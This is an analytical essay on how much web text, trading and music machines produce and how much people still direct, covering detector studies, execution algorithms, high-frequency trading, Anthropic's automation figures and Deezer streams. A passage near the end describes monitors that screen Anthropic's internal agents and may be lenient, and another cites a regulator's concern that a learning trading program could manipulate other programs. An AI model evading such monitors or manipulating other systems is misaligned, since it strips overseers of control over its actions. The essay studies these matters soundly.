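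For Pew's study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew about 490,000 pages of all kinds from archive snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026 and checked them with an openly available version of the AI-text detector Pangram. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited the text. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was over one-third.

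| Study | Share of what | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New articles, January to March 2026 | 49.9% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages published since ChatGPT, July 2026 sample | Over a third |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages, July 2026 sample | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | .edu and .gov pages, 2026 samples | About 1% |

Most of the gap comes from old pages. A page from 2015 that is still online counts toward the total behind Pew's 10%, but no chatbot could have written it. If over a third of the pages published after ChatGPT's release were flagged, and these make up nearly all of the 1,000 flagged pages in a sample of 10,000, then fewer than about 3,000 pages in the sample can be that new. The other 7,000 or so lower the overall share.

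With the old pages removed, Pew's figure is still only a third, compared with Graphite's half. Pew's newer pages go back to late 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, while Graphite's figure covers only articles published in early 2026. Pew's sample also includes pages that aren't articles, and people may use AI less often for those. The studies also used different detectors and different rules for deciding when an article counts as machine-written, so there is no reason to expect their figures to match exactly.

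Neither study covers the whole web. Common Crawl doesn't visit every page, and Belson found that its crawler is among those website owners most often ask to stay away. If the sites that keep it out rely more on human writers than other sites do, both studies overstate the machine share.

### How much detector error matters

AI detectors rely on statistical differences between human and machine writing, such as differences in word choice and sentence structure. They can wrongly flag human writing (a false positive) or miss machine writing (a false negative), and Graphite measured the rates of both errors.

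Graphite measured false positives on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, on the reasonable assumption that people had written almost all of them. The detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of these, an average of about 1.7%. To measure false negatives, Graphite had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each on the topics of older human articles. The detectors missed about 1.1% of these on average. Copyleaks did worst, missing 4.9% of the articles by Gemini.

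These rates make it possible to correct the 49.9%. The observed share consists of the machine-written articles that detectors catch and the human articles that they wrongly flag:

observed share = true share × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

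With Graphite's numbers, the corrected share is (0.499 − 0.017) / (1 − 0.017 − 0.011), or 49.6%. The correction is only 0.3 percentage points because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If machines wrote 496 of 1,000 articles, the detectors would miss five or six of them and wrongly flag eight or nine of the others.

Detection errors matter more when the share of machine-written text is low. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most of those flags must have been mistakes. If it still wrongly flags about 1% of human-written pages and misses no machine-written ones, a reported 10% corresponds to a true share of about 9%.

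In early 2026, the detector flagged 1.03% of 1,571 .edu pages and 0.76% of 669 .gov pages, or about 16 and 5 pages. Before ChatGPT, it flagged between 0.2% and 0.6% of pages on these sites. Machine-written text was clearly much rarer there than on .com sites, where the detector flagged 9.35% of pages, but the .edu and .gov counts are too small to estimate exactly how rare.

The correction also assumes that the detectors work as well on real articles as they did in Graphite's tests. In those tests, models wrote each article from a short summary and nobody edited the result, but people often edit what a model writes. Graphite also notes that detectors may do worse on models it didn't include. If detectors missed 20% of machine-written articles, for example, the true share would be about 62%. An error of that size could also hide growth, because the measured share could stay flat while machine-written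 articles became more common and harder to detect.

Graphite's count could also be too high. People who read a lot of machine-written text may start to write like it, and detectors may then wrongly flag more human articles than they did before 2022. If the false-positive rate had risen to 10%, the true share would be about 45%. Both rates are hypothetical, but they show that unmeasured errors could affect the estimate far more than the ones Graphite measured.

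Pew has some evidence that doesn't depend on a detector. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the rate of em dashes, which AI models use heavily, rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. This supports the finding that machine-written text has become more common, but it doesn't show what share of text is machine-written, since people use em dashes too.

### Articles with more than one author

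Even with a more accurate detector, researchers would have to decide how to count an article that a person and a model wrote together. As Axios noted in its report on the Graphite study, people use AI for outlining, drafting, rewriting and editing. Graphite put every such article in one of two groups, using a different rule for each detector. With Pangram, an article counted as mostly machine-written if the AI-written and AI-assisted parts together were longer than the human part. With Copyleaks, which has no category for assistance, the AI-written part had to be longer than the human part. With GPTZero, every article labelled "mixed" counted as machine-written.

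GPTZero labelled 6.4% of the articles as mixed. If Graphite had counted these as human-written, GPTZero's machine-written share would have fallen by about 6 points and the average of the three detectors by about 2 points, assuming that mixed articles were as common in recent quarters as in the whole sample. Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of articles. The difference between the detectors suggests that mixed writing is hard to identify, so the low numbers are weak evidence that it is rare.

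A detector also analyzes only the finished text. If a scientist writes down her argument and results and asks a model to turn them into readable English, the detector may class the article as machine-written, although every claim in it is hers. Another writer might ask a model what to argue and then put the answer into his own words. His article may be classed as human-written, although the model supplied the ideas. The detector can't show who chose the subject of either article, checked its facts or decided to publish it.

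### Where the 57% and 90% claims come from

Two often-repeated figures imply that machines had taken over online text earlier, or would take it over more completely, than these studies indicate. The first, a claim that AI had generated 57% of the web by 2024, comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, a January 2024 paper by Brian Thompson and colleagues.

"A Shocking Amount of the Web Is Machine Translated" analyzes a collection built from sentences that appeared on the web in more than one language. About 57% of these sentences had versions in at least three languages. The paper argues that machines had probably produced many of those translations, partly because their quality was poor. The 57% is not a share of the whole web, because the collection left out sentences that nobody had translated. It also doesn't measure writing by chatbots, since translation programs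 are much older and start from text that somebody has already written.

The other number is a forecast that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026. It became widely known through *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol wrote that "experts estimate that as much as 90%" of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". For this estimate, a footnote cites *Deepfakes*, a 2020 book by the writer Nina Schick.

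Schick gave a narrower version in *We need to talk about data*, an article for ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. She wrote that some experts, whom she didn't name, expected 90% of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years, and allowed that this might be "an ambitious estimate". If Europol's number originated with the same experts, a forecast about video became one about all online content. Europol also defined synthetic media as anything that AI had generated or manipulated, which could include a real video altered with AI.

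Later writers dropped more of the qualifications. The journalist Maggie Harrison quoted Europol's sentence accurately in *Experts*, but the headline changed "may be" to "will be". A September 2026 commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) described the forecast as Europol's own and gave it first as 92%, then as 90%. It also applied Graphite's estimate for new articles to all "information on the internet".

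For written text, the forecast was far too high. The largest machine share in either study was about 50%, which Graphite found among new articles. Pew found 10% among all pages in July 2026. Neither study examined video, so neither tests the narrower forecast that Schick reported.

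## Why most automated activity carries out decisions made by people

### One decision and 3,000 orders

A program can place an order without choosing what to buy. Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 600,000 shares of a company, a purchase called the *parent order*. She gives it to an *execution algorithm*, a program that carries out a trading decision somebody has already made. The program splits the purchase into 3,000 *child orders* of 200 shares each and sends them to the market over the day.

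The manager avoids sending one large order because other traders would notice it and raise their prices. *Algorithmic Trading*, a set of lecture slides (Osterrieder, 2026), follows a similar purchase through six hours of trading, in which the only human decision is to buy 500,000 shares. One program splits the purchase into 2,000 smaller orders. A second, called a smart order router, compares exchanges and private trading venues and picks one for each order. The sellers are often programs too. At the end of the day, a report compares the price the fund paid with a benchmark.

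In the $30 million purchase, machines carry out 3,000 of the 3,001 actions, or 99.97%, but they choose only the timing, price and venue of each child order. If those choices change the total cost by 0.1%, they make a $30,000 difference. If the company's shares later fall by 20%, the fund loses $6 million, or 200 times as much, because the manager chose that company. She can also change the order at noon or cancel any unfilled part.

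Osterrieder's slides acknowledge that a person who uses an execution algorithm "retains full strategic control", though they open with the warning that machines now trade "at speeds we cannot supervise". The warning is true of single child orders, since nobody can inspect an order that a program sends within microseconds, but the manager doesn't need to inspect each order to get the shares she wanted.

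### What two common methods leave to the program

The volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, is the average price of all trades in a share over some period, with larger trades counting for more:

VWAP = sum of (price × shares traded at that price) / total shares traded

A VWAP algorithm is designed to buy shares at close to the market's volume-weighted average price. It needs the size and direction of the parent order, a start and end time, and a forecast of how trading volume will be spread over the day. The user usually adds a price limit. The program then determines how many shares to buy in each interval, what price to offer and where to send each child order. When the purchase is complete, the manager can compare the average price paid with the market's.

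The program gets close to VWAP by buying more when the market is busier. Here is an invented day, with the fund's purchase under a good volume forecast and under no forecast at all:

| Part of the day | Market volume | Price | Fund buys in proportion to volume | Fund buys evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3 million | $49.90 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Midday | 1 million | $50.00 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
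| Afternoon | 2 million | $50.20 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Total cost | | | $30,010,000 | $30,020,000 |

The market's VWAP is about $50.02, which is what the fund pays if it buys in proportion to volume. Buying evenly costs it $10,000 more. If the price had been falling instead of rising, the even schedule could have cost less.

*Implementation shortfall* compares the purchase with the price at the moment the manager made her decision. It also counts shares that the program failed to buy. Leaving out fees, the formula is:

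shortfall = (average price paid − decision price) × shares bought + (final price − decision price) × shares not bought

If the decision price was $50 and the program bought only 500,000 shares, at an average of $50.02, before the price reached $51, the shortfall is $10,000 on the shares it bought and $100,000 on the 100,000 it didn't buy.

An algorithm designed to keep the shortfall low must set a pace for buying. Buying all 600,000 shares in the first hour might push the price up by an average of 10 cents, which costs $60,000. Spreading the purchase over the day might reduce that to 2 cents, or $12,000, but the market could move by 50 cents in the meantime, which would cost or save the fund $300,000. The program takes in the order, the decision price, estimates of both effects and a setting for urgency, then calculates how much to buy early and how much to leave for later. The result is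 again a purchase, this time with a shortfall that the manager can check.

A person's choice between the two methods can matter more than anything the program does. Suppose the price climbs from $50 to $52 during the day and VWAP is $51. A VWAP algorithm that pays $51 has done what its user asked, but the fund has paid $600,000 more than it would have at the decision price of $50.

Both methods are widely used. In a 2025 survey of hedge funds reported in *Beyond the Data* (Cocksedge, 2026), 74% of respondents used VWAP algorithms. About a quarter used a version of implementation shortfall that handles a basket of shares together, up from 11% in 2021. Implementation shortfall accounted for 20% of algorithmic volume in US shares in 2020, according to Coalition Greenwich (2021).

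Execution algorithms can't account for all automated trading, and in some markets they probably account for a minority. In S&P 500 futures, Haynes and Roberts's data imply that about 97% of large accounts' automated volume consisted of purchases and sales that offset each other within a day. A fund building up a holding wouldn't sell it the same day, so most of that volume must come from programs that decide for themselves when to buy and sell. It therefore matters how much freedom those programs have in making those decisions.

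### Three levels of discretion

The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, separates execution algorithms from *trading algorithms*, which can take the trading decision themselves. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *AFM publishes Market Watch on algorithmic trading* (2023), the regulator counted about 75% of transactions on Dutch venues as algorithmic, a share that includes both. Trading algorithms also differ among themselves, because in some of them people wrote the rules and in others the program derived its rules from data. This gives a rough ranking by discretion:

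| System | What people decide | What the program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Execution algorithm | What to trade, how much and by when | Timing, price and venue of each child order |
| Market maker with set rules | The pricing rule and the limits on risk | Each quote, by applying the rule |
| Learned strategy that chooses trades | The objective, the training data and the limits | Which trades to make, by rules it derived from data |

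A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the small difference between the two prices. Suppose a firm's program offers to buy a share at $49.99 and to sell it at $50.01. The firm doesn't want a large *inventory* (the securities it holds at a given moment), so its programmers add a rule that lowers both prices by one cent for every 1,000 shares the program has accumulated. After buying 3,000 shares, the program offers to buy at $49.96 and to sell at $49.98, which attracts buyers and discourages sellers. The program may make 50,000 trades a day this way. People chose the rule that produced these trades, though nobody chose any of them individually, and if they change one cent to two, the program's behaviour changes at once.

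The best evidence on the third level comes from the Netherlands, where several large high-speed trading firms are based. The Dutch regulator AFM surveyed and interviewed firms in 2022 for *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*. There were four firms, all trading with their own money, according to AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*. Between 80% and 100% of their algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component.

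Nearly all of these algorithms used machine learning only to forecast a price. A model estimated where the price was going from hundreds or thousands of measurements, such as the recent price trend and the balance between waiting buy and sell orders. Programmers had decided in advance how the program would act on that estimate. In the AFM's simplified example, the program sends a buy order if the model forecasts a higher price one second from now. The AFM found no use of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which action to take in each situation by trying actions and measuring the profit or loss.

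Even with a fixed trading rule, the learned forecast can effectively make the decisions. If the rule is to buy whenever the forecast points up, the forecast determines every purchase, and nobody wrote the forecast's rules by hand. The AFM concedes in a footnote that the decision logic of such a program could be called fundamentally different from an older program's, though it chose not to call it that. These algorithms fit between the second and third levels because they choose trades by learned rules but can't invent a new kind of behaviour. The AFM thinks a reinforcement-learning program told to maximise profit probably would invent new behaviour, and that it might learn to manipulate other programs if they were easy to fool.

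The AFM warns that its sample doesn't represent high-frequency trading in general and that its findings, now four years old, could date quickly. Its newer survey of 323 institutions, *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), found that 53% used AI or aimed to within a year. The figure rose to 75% in the leading groups, which were large fund managers and firms trading their own money. The firms trading their own money used AI to forecast prices and optimise trading strategies. "Optimising" could mean anything from adjusting one number in a human-written rule to letting a program design the rule. In April 2026, the AFM also named as a risk that AI agents could find ways to trade with each other without human involvement.

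Neither these sources nor ESMA's 2026 guidance gives the share of trades that learned strategies choose. Learned forecasts were already standard at a few very active firms in 2022, but it is unknown how far trading has since moved to programs that choose their own actions.

The ranking also applies outside finance. An AI fetcher resembles an execution algorithm, since a user asks a question and the program chooses which pages to retrieve. A crawler is more like the market maker. No person chooses the individual pages, but a company decides what the collection is for, where the crawler starts and how often it returns.

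Machine-written articles are harder to classify because how much the language model decides depends on the prompt. A model that rewords finished notes chooses only the wording, while one given just a list of popular search terms also chooses the claims and examples. Both are learned systems, so the type of system alone doesn't determine how much it decides. Even in the second case, a person chose to fill a website with articles about those search terms, and may not have cared what the articles said.

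### Formal and real authority

A serious objection to this view is that someone who delegates a task without understanding how the program does it, or approves its output without checking, may be only nominally in charge. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) examines the same problem among people. It distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often little real authority, because the directors know far more about the company.

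In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose a project. The boss finds out which projects are good with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because picking blindly could be worse. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Before the cost of her own effort, the boss can expect:

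*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

Suppose the boss is informed 10% of the time and the subordinate 90% of the time. The subordinate then effectively makes the decision in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of cases, although the boss could overrule him in every one. She still gets 83% of the best possible result if α is 0.9, but only 34% if α is 0.3. The objection is right that people who don't check have little real authority, but how much they lose depends on whether the subordinate, or the program, is pursuing what they want.

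A fund manager who can't explain why her program bought 200 shares at 10:14 has given up real authority over timing, but she still decides what the fund owns. She chose the company, and she can check whether the shares arrived and compare the price with the volume-weighted average price (VWAP). Understanding how the program works would help her if something went wrong, but she can judge the result without it.

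Aghion and Tirole's model needs some adjusting to fit a program, because the subordinate in it may prefer a project that is less work or better for his career. An execution algorithm has no such interests, but the broker who supplies it has its own. Osterrieder asks his students whether a router picks the venue that is best for the customer or for the broker. If the router favours the broker and the customer can't tell, the customer has lost some real authority to the broker, and both are people or firms run by people.

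The objection is much stronger against approval without checking. If a trader had to approve each of the 3,000 child orders over six hours, she would have about seven seconds for each. She would have formal authority over every order but almost no chance to judge it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and automated work often involves both. The trader would have more control if she set a price limit in the morning and spent the day watching the total.

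A record of constant approval doesn't prove that the approver is powerless. The essay *Rubber stamp errors* points out that some rubber stamps are powerful because the possibility of refusal keeps the other side from proposing anything unacceptable. Programmers who know that a risk manager rejects orders above $1 million may build their program so that it never sends one. The risk manager then approves everything but still limits the size of every order. This works only if she would notice an unacceptable order. The approval rate can't show whether she would, so someone would have to test her by sending a few.

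Learned strategies are the hardest case. The firms in the AFM's study were not very concerned that their models were difficult to explain, and argued that a program should be judged by its orders. The fund manager made the same argument, and it holds as long as problems show up in the orders in time. The AFM replied that somebody has to be able to explain an algorithm's behaviour when it seems to disturb the market.

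### Doing and directing at one AI company

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one of the few organisations that publish figures on both how much work machines do and who directs it. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure is a share of the lines of code that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have also said 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

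The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Twenty percent of that is 1.6 times the 2024 amount, so we can't tell from the 80% figure alone whether people write less code than before. Some of the remaining 20% is also auto-generated, and Anthropic notes that lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added the R&D Automation Index. Its percentages are shares of the company's AI research and development work, so they aren't comparable with a share of lines of code. The index uses the 0-to-5 scale in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", and at level 5 it is autonomous.

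According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

On Epoch AI's scale, "leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. It doesn't mean that Claude chose the direction of the research. The fund manager has a similar relationship with her execution algorithm, although Claude has far more freedom in how it does the work.

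Some separate evidence on who directs automated work comes from an Anthropic project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

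In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models for a better next step. A separate Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Choosing the next step within a project is also a smaller decision than choosing the project, and Anthropic says Claude still lags well behind people at choosing goals.

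The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March, but the rise is steep either way. The scale may explain part of it, because a modest improvement can move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at about the same time. The share can therefore grow 26-fold without Claude's role in the research growing nearly that much. Still, a February description of who directs AI research was badly out of date by August.

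All these figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the work for the index, based on internal records such as Slack messages. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale "quite subjective", so a different rater might have put the 26% noticeably higher or lower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside check on a related question, how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR, an evaluation organisation, had unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't easily examine it.

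The index measures how much of the work Claude does, and a high score is possible with either good or bad supervision. For this reason, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate metrics for the extent of automation and the oversight of it. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If engineers spent as much time reading code as they did in 2024, each line would get an eighth of the attention it got then. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change. In a test on past changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of Anthropic's website.

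About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000. That rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitors were lenient. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Engineers also supervise the agents they use, but beyond that, people's authority over the agents depends largely on whether the monitors pick the right cases for them to review.

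## Why volume overstates influence over outcomes

### Turnover and ownership

Programs that decide for themselves when to buy and sell mostly reverse their trades within the day. Trading volume counts all of those trades, even when the programs hold almost no position at the close.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and 5 million of them change hands in a day. A market maker's program starts the day with no shares, buys 1,001,000 and sells 999,000. If purchases and sales are counted separately, the day's total is 10 million shares, and the program accounts for 2 million of them, or 20%. At the close it holds 2,000 shares, or 0.002% of the company. Votes are normally proportional to shares owned, so if the shareholders voted that evening, the program's owner would have 0.002% of the votes.

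*Turnover* is the number of shares traded in a period divided by the number that exist. Here it is 5% a day, or 12.5 times the whole company in a year of 250 trading days. Even so, most shares may have kept the same owners all year while traders passed a few back and forth.

How much a trader adds to volume depends on how long it keeps what it buys:

shares bought per day = average holding / average number of days held

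Trading volume gives the most weight to whoever holds shares for the shortest time. A pension fund that holds 5 million shares and keeps each for five years, or 1,250 trading days, buys an average of 4,000 a day. A market maker that holds an average of 2,000 shares and keeps each for 47 seconds buys about a million a day. The market maker trades 250 times as much as the pension fund but owns 1/2,500 as much of the company.

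### Sixteen accounts and a third of the volume

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues measured this difference for each account. They used exchange records of trades in the main S&P 500 future from 3 to 6 May 2010, which identified the account on each side. More than 15,000 accounts traded.

Kirilenko and colleagues looked for accounts that bought and sold all day without building up a position. To qualify, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the first three days. Its end-of-day position had to average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its position during the day could typically differ from that final position by no more than 0.5% of daily volume. The researchers called the 16 most active of these accounts high-frequency traders and the rest market makers.

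About 15 high-frequency accounts traded on an average day. On 3–5 May they produced 34.22% of the volume, or about 820,000 of the roughly 2.4 million contracts traded daily. Yet their combined inventory never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, about 0.5% of what they traded in a day. At about $50,000 per contract, they traded some $41 billion a day and held a net position of at most $200 million.

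The researchers selected accounts with small inventories, so it's unsurprising that the inventories were small on 3–5 May. But they also found that these few accounts produced a third of the volume despite their small positions. The selection rules didn't apply to 6 May, when prices crashed, yet the accounts' combined inventory still stayed within about 4,000 contracts. One fund set out to sell 75,000 contracts that afternoon, almost 19 times as many as the high-frequency accounts ever held combined.

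The figure of 4,000 contracts is a net total, so one account's purchases can cancel out another's sales. It also comes from a single market over four days. Futures carry no voting rights, so the inventories show who gains or loses when prices move, not who owns companies. If the index fell by 1%, a long position of 4,000 contracts would lose about $2 million.

As prices fell on 6 May 2010, high-frequency accounts continued to adjust their inventories in much the same way as before. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026) applied a similar model to market makers with formal obligations in 148 sharp price falls, and found that they did change their trading. The 2010 pattern is therefore a poor guide to how fast traders in general behave under stress.

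### Influence on prices over the next few seconds

A trader can move a price without keeping anything it buys, so a small inventory doesn't rule out influence. The main evidence that high-frequency traders have this influence comes from research on *price discovery*, the process by which information gets into prices. *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013), a working paper published as a journal article in 2014, examines 120 US stocks in 2008 and 2009. It uses data in which the Nasdaq exchange had marked the trades of 26 high-frequency firms.

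They divided each stock's price into two parts:

observed price = efficient price + pricing error

The efficient price reflects what traders know about the company, and changes in it last, whereas a pricing error fades. If a fund's large sale pushes the price from $50 to $49.90 and the price then recovers, the ten-cent drop was a pricing error. If good earnings lift the price to $52 and it stays there, the efficient price has risen.

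High-frequency firms tended to buy when the efficient price was rising and to trade against pricing errors, even on the most volatile days. They did this by accepting prices others had posted. Their own posted offers did worse, because better-informed traders tended to accept them just before the price moved. Brogaard and colleagues conclude that, overall, these firms made prices more accurate.

If so, the firms influence an outcome that matters to everyone who trades. But their trades predicted price changes less than three or four seconds ahead, and some of those trades were probably reactions to public news that would have moved the price anyway. Brogaard and colleagues say nobody knows how other traders would have behaved without high-frequency firms. Slower traders might have put the same information into prices a little later.

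High-frequency trading also affects what other investors pay. For example, a market maker may be offering shares at $50.01 when good news arrives. Before it can raise its offer to $50.03, a faster firm buys at $50.01 and gains two cents a share at the market maker's expense. Traders call this *quote sniping*. Market makers who expect it may protect themselves by offering everyone slightly worse prices.

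Kirilenko and colleagues found signs of such races in S&P 500 futures. They looked at the last 100 contracts bought at the lowest available selling price before that price rose, and the first 100 bought at the new price. The high-frequency share on 3–5 May changed sharply between the two:

| Contracts sold at the lowest selling price | Share of buyers who accepted the price | Share of sellers who had posted it |
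|---|---|---|
| All | 34.0% | 34.3% |
| Last 100 before a rise | 57.7% | 28.7% |
| First 100 at the new price | 14.8% | 37.9% |

In the moments before prices rose, high-frequency accounts did well over half of the buying that used up the remaining offers. They accounted for a third of total volume, which therefore understates their part in these price changes. The pattern was much the same when prices fell. The records leave out failed orders, so they can't show how many traders lost each race.

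The price changes were small. In the second after high-frequency accounts bought more than they sold, the price rose by an average of 17% of the smallest possible price step, or about $2 on a $50,000 contract. Such amounts add up over hundreds of thousands of contracts, but are far too small to change whether a pension fund wants to own US shares.

Neither paper tests whether high-frequency traders influence which companies get capital over the years. A company that plans to sell new shares next spring will hardly care whether its price reflects today's news now or four seconds from now. High-frequency traders could more plausibly affect companies' financing through trading costs. If sniping makes a company's shares expensive to trade, investors may pay less for them, and the company may raise less money. But high-frequency firms may also reduce investors' costs by trading against pricing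 errors. To show that these programs direct capital, researchers would have to measure the net effect on companies' financing.

### Which articles people find

Publishing an article online doesn't guarantee that it reaches readers. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in ten subject areas in June 2025 and kept the English-language articles. A detector called Surfer classed 86% of them as human-written and 14% as machine-written.

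Graphite also turned 1,000 of the search terms into questions for ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search service that answers in sentences and cites its sources. People had written 82% of the articles each service cited. Graphite separately estimated that almost 50% of articles published in early 2025 were machine-written.

If anything, the detector's errors make the 14% too high. In Graphite's tests, Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of machine-written ones. The correction used earlier for new articles lowers the Google share from 14% to about 10% and the chatbot share from 18% to about 14.5%. But Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported that the machine-written articles in the test came from GPT-4o, and Surfer may miss more text from newer models.

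The age of the articles is a bigger problem for the comparison. The 50% covers only new articles, while Graphite mentions no date limit for its search sample. Pew's 10%, which covers pages of all ages, may be a fairer baseline, although it isn't limited to articles and comes from a year later. Compared with that figure, machine-written text doesn't look underrepresented in Google.

Graphite has better evidence from the order of the results. Only 7% of the articles in first place were machine-written, compared with 14% overall. For search terms that returned both kinds, Graphite picked one of each at random, and the human-written articles tended to rank higher. The difference was far too large to be chance. These rankings don't show that Google penalises machine-written text, because older articles are more often human-written and have had more time to collect links and readers.

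The study suggests that people who searched Google for these terms in mid-2025 mostly found human-written articles, whatever the reason. Doubling the number of machine-written articles on the web would not have doubled their share of what people read. Graphite, which advises companies on getting traffic from search, expects that machine-written drafts with heavy human editing might do better, but it didn't test them.

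### Uploads and listening on Deezer

Music services can count plays directly, which makes the same comparison easier. Deezer, a French streaming service, now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from about 50,000 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter*. These tracks make up more than half of daily uploads.

AI music makes up more than 50% of new uploads but only 1% to 3% of streams, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The upload share covers only new tracks, while the streaming share covers listening to the whole catalogue, most of which is older. New human-made tracks also have to compete with decades of popular songs.

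Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across the catalogue. In such fraud, people typically use bots to play a track over and over so that they can collect royalties. If the 85% still holds, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. Machines would then produce both the music and most of its plays, but the people running the fraud decide how to use them.

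AI-generated tracks would account for at most about a third of fraudulent streams on Deezer. Even if they made up 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fake, that would be 2.55% of all streams, compared with the 8% that are fraudulent overall.

Fake streams can take money from artists because streaming services pay by volume. Spotify, Apple Music and several others divide royalties in proportion to each artist's share of total streams, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Suppose a service pays out $1 million for 100 million streams, and a singer with 100,000 of them gets $1,000. If bots add 5 million streams that nobody detects, her payment falls to about $952, though she has lost no listeners. Deezer says it excludes fraudulent streams from payment. If a service didn't, bots could redirect money without influencing anyone's taste in music.

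A kind of music can also reach many people while making up a small share of streams. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their libraries. In a survey of listeners in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none, so AI-generated music clearly reaches many people who don't know it. This wide reach is compatible with a tiny share of listening, since one track in a library of 500 is only 0.2% of the music.

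### Training data and automated filters

Readership doesn't measure all of an article's influence, because an article no one reads can still affect future AI models if developers collect it as training data. Axios reported that researchers had warned that models trained on machine-written articles could create a feedback loop of low-quality text.

Suppose a collection contains 900 human-written pages with 100 readers each and 100 machine-written pages with 10 readers each. The machine-written pages get about 1% of the visits. But if a developer trains a model once on every page, the machine-written pages make up 10% of the pages it learns from. The model might pick up their errors and favourite phrases without anyone intending it.

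Volume therefore matters more for training than for reading, and having few visitors doesn't make machine-written articles unimportant. The relevant figure, though, is the machine-written share of all the text a developer uses, not of newly published articles. That share would be about 10% of pages in a collection like Pew's, and higher in one limited to recent years. Developers also choose which pages to keep and how often to use them, so they can reduce the share of machine-written text to the extent that their detectors recognise it.

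The other difficulty is that a machine usually does the filtering. Google's software ranks articles, and a chatbot picks the pages it cites. Deezer automatically detects AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which it says is why they get only 1% to 3% of streams. That small share is therefore weak evidence that listeners reject AI-generated music, and human-written articles at the top of Google don't prove that people control what others read.

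AI-generated tracks made up 0.38% of plays on the French music service Qobuz, which judged 60% of those plays fraudulent, according to Phonandroid's *Cette plateforme française a osé compter les écoutes de musique IA*. More than a third of the AI-generated albums, containing nearly four million tracks, had never been played. Qobuz attributes the low share of plays to having people rather than algorithms choose its recommendations. This suggests that AI-generated music can remain a small share of listening without an automated recommendation filter, although Qobuz's audience differs from those of other services and the explanation comes from the company.

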